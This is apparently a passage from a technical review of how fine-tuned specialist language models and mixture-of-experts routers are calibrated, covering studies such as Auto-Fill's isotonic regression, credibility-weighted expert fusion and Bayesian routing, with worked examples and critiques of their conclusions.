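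The errors on the second task look a little like those of an MCL specialist. Of the 368 cases that only the medical model got wrong, 367 were ordinary terms that it called jargon. Its scores for the two options differed by an average of 3.04 in these cases, which corresponds to a confidence of about 95%. In the 197 cases that only the general model got wrong, the average difference was 1.64, which corresponds to a confidence of about 84%.

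Keng and Sun also measured how much each part of the two models contributed to the answers. The parts that contributed most were largely the same in both, so fine-tuning seems to have changed how strongly the model relies on existing knowledge, not where it stores that knowledge. This fits the idea that a fine-tuned specialist keeps much of the general model. But both tasks are medical, and the study covers one pair of models, so the calibration result applies only to this specialist in its own field.

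### Evidence from outside the specialty

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) compares models trained on one programming language with models trained on eight. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of less competent people to overestimate their ability. The researchers measured absolute confidence by having each model rate its confidence in each of its answers from 0 to 1. They measured relative confidence by having the model pick which of two questions it was more confident about, then turning many such choices into scores with a rating system like the one used in chess. They call the absolute score minus the relative score "overestimation".

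They then calculated the rank correlation between overestimation and accuracy, which is 1 when ranking the cases by either measure gives the same order. It was 0.775 for the base models, 0.831 after training on all eight languages and 0.921 after training on one. They conclude that specialisation strengthens the Dunning-Kruger effect, and that narrower training strengthens it more.

These numbers don't support that conclusion. A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the overestimation, since values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 give the same correlation as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The positive sign also means that overestimation tends to be higher where accuracy is higher, the opposite of the Dunning-Kruger effect. A single correlation for each kind of training can't show whether a model trained only on Python became overconfident about Prolog.

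In the same study, the researchers measured overconfidence more directly in general models, by subtracting accuracy from confidence on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The models were more overconfident in languages where they did badly, such as COBOL and Prolog. Language models can therefore be overconfident on unfamiliar subjects without any specialist training. To show that specialisation adds to this, researchers have to compare each specialist with the general model it came from.

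In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 48 agents, each run by a language model, and asked the agents whether statements about medical treatments were correct, incorrect or neither. In some groups, every agent used the same general Llama model. Other groups also included versions fine-tuned on fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and mathematics, so many of the specialists were answering outside their field.

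Before the agents saw each other's answers, 70% to 72% of those in the mixed groups, on average, gave the most common answer. When all agents used the general model and differed only in the role named in their instructions, 65% of the runs began in complete agreement. Fine-tuning therefore made the models' answers much more varied, which reduces the risk that they all repeat the same inherited mistake.

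Lower agreement among the agents doesn't mean that each agent is less confident. If 70% of them answer "correct" and 30% answer "incorrect", each could be 99% confident in its answer or just over 50% confident. The result therefore doesn't show whether specialists are more or less confident outside their field than the general model is.

*Auto-Fill* has a clearer example of a confidently wrong specialist. Its three table-filling specialists are copies of one small language model, one fine-tuned for recalling facts, one for reasoning in words and one for writing code. When its designers tested the reasoning specialist alone on tables that require outside knowledge, fewer than 90% of even its most confident answers were right on some collections of tables.

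The specialist's training may be part of the reason. A larger "teacher" model attempted each training case ten times, and the designers discarded the case if every attempt failed. The specialist therefore trained on few cases where its confidence should have been close to zero, much as an MCL member gets no gradient from unassigned examples. But the general model it started from failed the same 90% test on nine of the eleven table collections, so specialisation didn't create the problem.

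### Calibrating each specialist

The three specialists in *Auto-Fill* produce confidence scores in different ways, so their raw scores aren't comparable. The knowledge specialist's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens (pieces of words) in its answer. The reasoning specialist outputs its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The coding specialist writes a program that computes the whole column, and its score is the share of the column's known values that the program reproduces.

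The designers convert all three into probabilities with isotonic regression, fitted separately for each specialist on 2,000 held-out cases. If $c_j$ is the raw confidence on case $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the method finds the function $g$ that solves

$$\min_g \sum_j \big(g(c_j) - y_j\big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(c_j) \le g(c_k) \ \text{ whenever } c_j \le c_k$$

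Suppose a specialist gives 100 answers at each of four raw scores, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and gets 50%, 70%, 60% and 90% of them right. Accuracy drops from 70% to 60% as the raw score rises from 0.7 to 0.8, which violates the constraint, so the method merges those two groups and assigns their average accuracy to both. The calibrated values are 0.50, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.90.

The table compares this method with raw scores and with two methods that fit curves of a fixed shape. The first four numeric columns give expected calibration errors. The last two give recall, the share of all missing values that the system filled in correctly while keeping at least 90% of its answers right. "New sources" are table collections that the specialists didn't train on.

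| Method | Knowledge | Reasoning | Coding | Mean | Recall, familiar sources | Recall, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.201 | 0.111 | 0.035 | 0.116 | 0.434 | 0.694 |
| Platt scaling | 0.114 | 0.082 | 0.032 | 0.076 | 0.424 | 0.683 |
| Beta calibration | 0.030 | 0.110 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.482 | 0.715 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.503 | 0.733 |

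Isotonic regression has the lowest mean error and the highest recall. The largest correction was to the knowledge specialist, which had been underconfident, so not all of these specialists were overconfident, the fault CMCL was designed to fix. The coding specialist was nearly calibrated from the start, probably because its confidence comes from checking its program against the given table. That check can also expose a bad program when the table is unfamiliar.

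The designers also tried a learned router that predicts which specialist to use, similar to vMCL's choice network. Its recall was only 0.158 on familiar sources and 0.423 on new ones. They explain that the router's confidence concerns the choice of specialist, not whether that specialist's answer is right. When the system had to fill in every missing value, the router was 63.4% accurate, compared with 69.0% for calibrated selection. This gap is much smaller than the one in recall, which suggests that the router's main weakness was deciding when to abstain.

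### Why familiar data gives no guarantee

Isotonic regression estimates how often a specialist is right at each raw score on the held-out data. If those data come from several domains, the calibrated value at score $c$ is approximately

$$g(c) \approx \sum_d w_d(c)\, a_d(c)$$

where $a_d(c)$ is the specialist's accuracy in domain $d$ at that score, and $w_d(c)$ is the share of held-out answers with that score that come from domain $d$. A domain missing from the held-out data has a weight of zero, so accuracy there has no effect on the calibration.

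Suppose a medical specialist often gives a raw confidence of 0.9, and at that score it gets 80% of medical questions right but only 30% of legal ones. Calibration on medical questions changes 0.9 to 0.8, which is correct for medicine but 0.5 too high for law. Adding an equal number of legal questions with that score would change the calibrated value to 0.55. The calibration error on the mixed data would then be zero, even though the value is 0.25 too low for medicine and 0.25 too high for law. As with plain MCL, calibration can't separate the two domains when their questions get the same raw score.

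Calibration stays accurate in a new domain only if the specialist's accuracy at each raw score is the same there. *Auto-Fill*'s results on new sources don't test this. To measure recall, *Auto-Fill* ranks the answers by calibrated confidence and uses the test set's correct answers to find where accuracy falls below 90%. Higher recall therefore shows better ranking, but not that answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 were right 90% of the time. The paper gives a single calibration error for each specialist, without separating familiar from new sources. The new sources also involve the same task, so they are a milder test than giving legal questions to a medical model.

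Choosing the most confident specialist can also undo calibration on familiar data. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two specialists are both right on 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Specialist A always reports 0.6 confidence, while B reports 0.9 on easy questions and 0.3 on hard ones. Both are perfectly calibrated over all the questions. But the system picks A on every hard question, because 0.6 is higher than 0.3, and A's answers to those questions are right only 30% of the time.

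### Weighting specialists by the question

Another approach weights the specialists' answers differently for each question and then combines them. *Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts* (Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2026) uses a probabilistic circuit, a network that represents a joint probability distribution and can compute exact conditional probabilities from it. The circuit learns from labelled questions how the experts' answers relate to the right one, and a numerical summary of each question's meaning adjusts the circuit's settings.

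One version of the method takes the circuit's prediction as the final answer. The other averages the experts' predictions, weighting each expert by its "credibility", which is the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions with and without that expert. If the circuit assigns two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with an expert's prediction, but 0.5 each without it, that expert's credibility is 0.37 before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. An expert whose removal changes nothing has a credibility of zero, even if it is right. Credibility therefore measures an expert's influence on the circuit's prediction, and it reflects reliability only to the extent that the circuit has learned which experts are reliable on that kind of question.

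Tenali and colleagues tested the method on ten subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, grouped into medicine, physics and computer science.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expert chosen at random | 62.62% |
| Weighted average with fixed learned weights | 66.54% |
| Circuit's own prediction | 64.83% |
| Average weighted by credibility for each question | 66.54% |
| Expert whose field matches the question | 67.16% |

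The circuit's own prediction had the lowest calibration error, but it was slightly less accurate than the average with fixed weights. Weighting by credibility only matched that average. The standard deviations over three runs were about two to four points, so it's unclear which method of combining experts is most accurate.

The three experts were also the same Gemini model, instructed to act as different specialists. In the simulations by Savcisens and colleagues, such roles had no significant effect on how far a group moved toward agreement, but adding fine-tuned models had a large effect. A method that works on role-playing copies of one model may therefore work differently on separately trained models.

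### Uncertainty in the router

The experts in a mixture-of-experts language model are small sub-networks inside the model's layers. For each token, a router scores the experts in a layer and activates only the few with the highest scores. These experts train together and don't give separate answers, so they differ from both MCL members and separately fine-tuned models.

Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, found that the choice of experts can be unstable. Li added a little noise to the router's input in a three-billion-parameter model and compared the experts the router selected with and without it. The average overlap, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was only 0.65.

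Li's best method replaces the fixed scores with a probability distribution over scores. It works in three steps for each token:

1. A small added network predicts the average score of each expert and how the scores vary together.
2. The router draws several sets of scores from this distribution and converts each set into probabilities with softmax.
3. It averages the probabilities and activates the experts with the highest averages.

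This raised the overlap to 0.897 and increased computation by about 1%. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions that the model had trained for, it reduced calibration error by more than 94% with little change in accuracy.

Li also tested whether a model fine-tuned only on OpenBookQA could recognise medical exam questions as unfamiliar. With the new router, the entropy of the model's final answer separated the two sets of questions better, raising the AUROC from 0.762 to 0.853. This doesn't show whether the model's stated confidence on the medical questions was accurate. Li measured calibration on medical questions only after fine-tuning the model on them.

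The entropy of the router's choices was much less useful, with an AUROC of 0.692, which agrees with the poor results for gate weights in image models. Another version of the router learned a temperature for each token, which was meant to rise when the model was uncertain. That temperature detected unfamiliar questions with an AUROC of 0.512, hardly better than chance. According to Li, the router learned to keep the temperature low everywhere because that suited the training task.

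### Training on boundary cases

These methods do little to control how the specialists themselves behave outside their field. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, proposes changing the specialists through "boundary-aware calibration", so that their confidence reflects the limits of their field. The argument comes from research on human experts, who can do worse than novices on problems that look familiar but have different causes. For example, a specialist in human medicine might confidently give a cat a dose that is safe for humans, although cats process some drugs very differently.

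Mars distinguishes two ways a system of specialists can fail. The router may choose the wrong specialist because the question resembles that specialist's field, or no suitable specialist may exist. The first case resembles an unassigned example in MCL, and the second resembles an out-of-distribution input. Mars suggests activating several specialists to check whether they disagree, and looking for gaps in their coverage.

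The paper is purely theoretical, and Mars says an experiment is still to come. Developers could apply CMCL's uniform target to a specialist language model by training it on multiple-choice questions from neighbouring fields, with equal target probability for every answer letter. But this could erase knowledge that the specialist inherited from the general model, much like the loss that Mun and colleagues found with CMCL.

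A uniform target makes less sense for written answers. A language model chooses one token at a time from a vocabulary of many thousands, and giving them all equal probability would produce gibberish. An explicit rejection like AMCL's "not my class" is easier to adapt, because the model can write that the question is outside its field and the router can then try another specialist. The training data would need to include questions close to the boundary, such as veterinary questions for a medical model, since a model that learns to reject questions about contract law may still be overconfident on veterinary ones.
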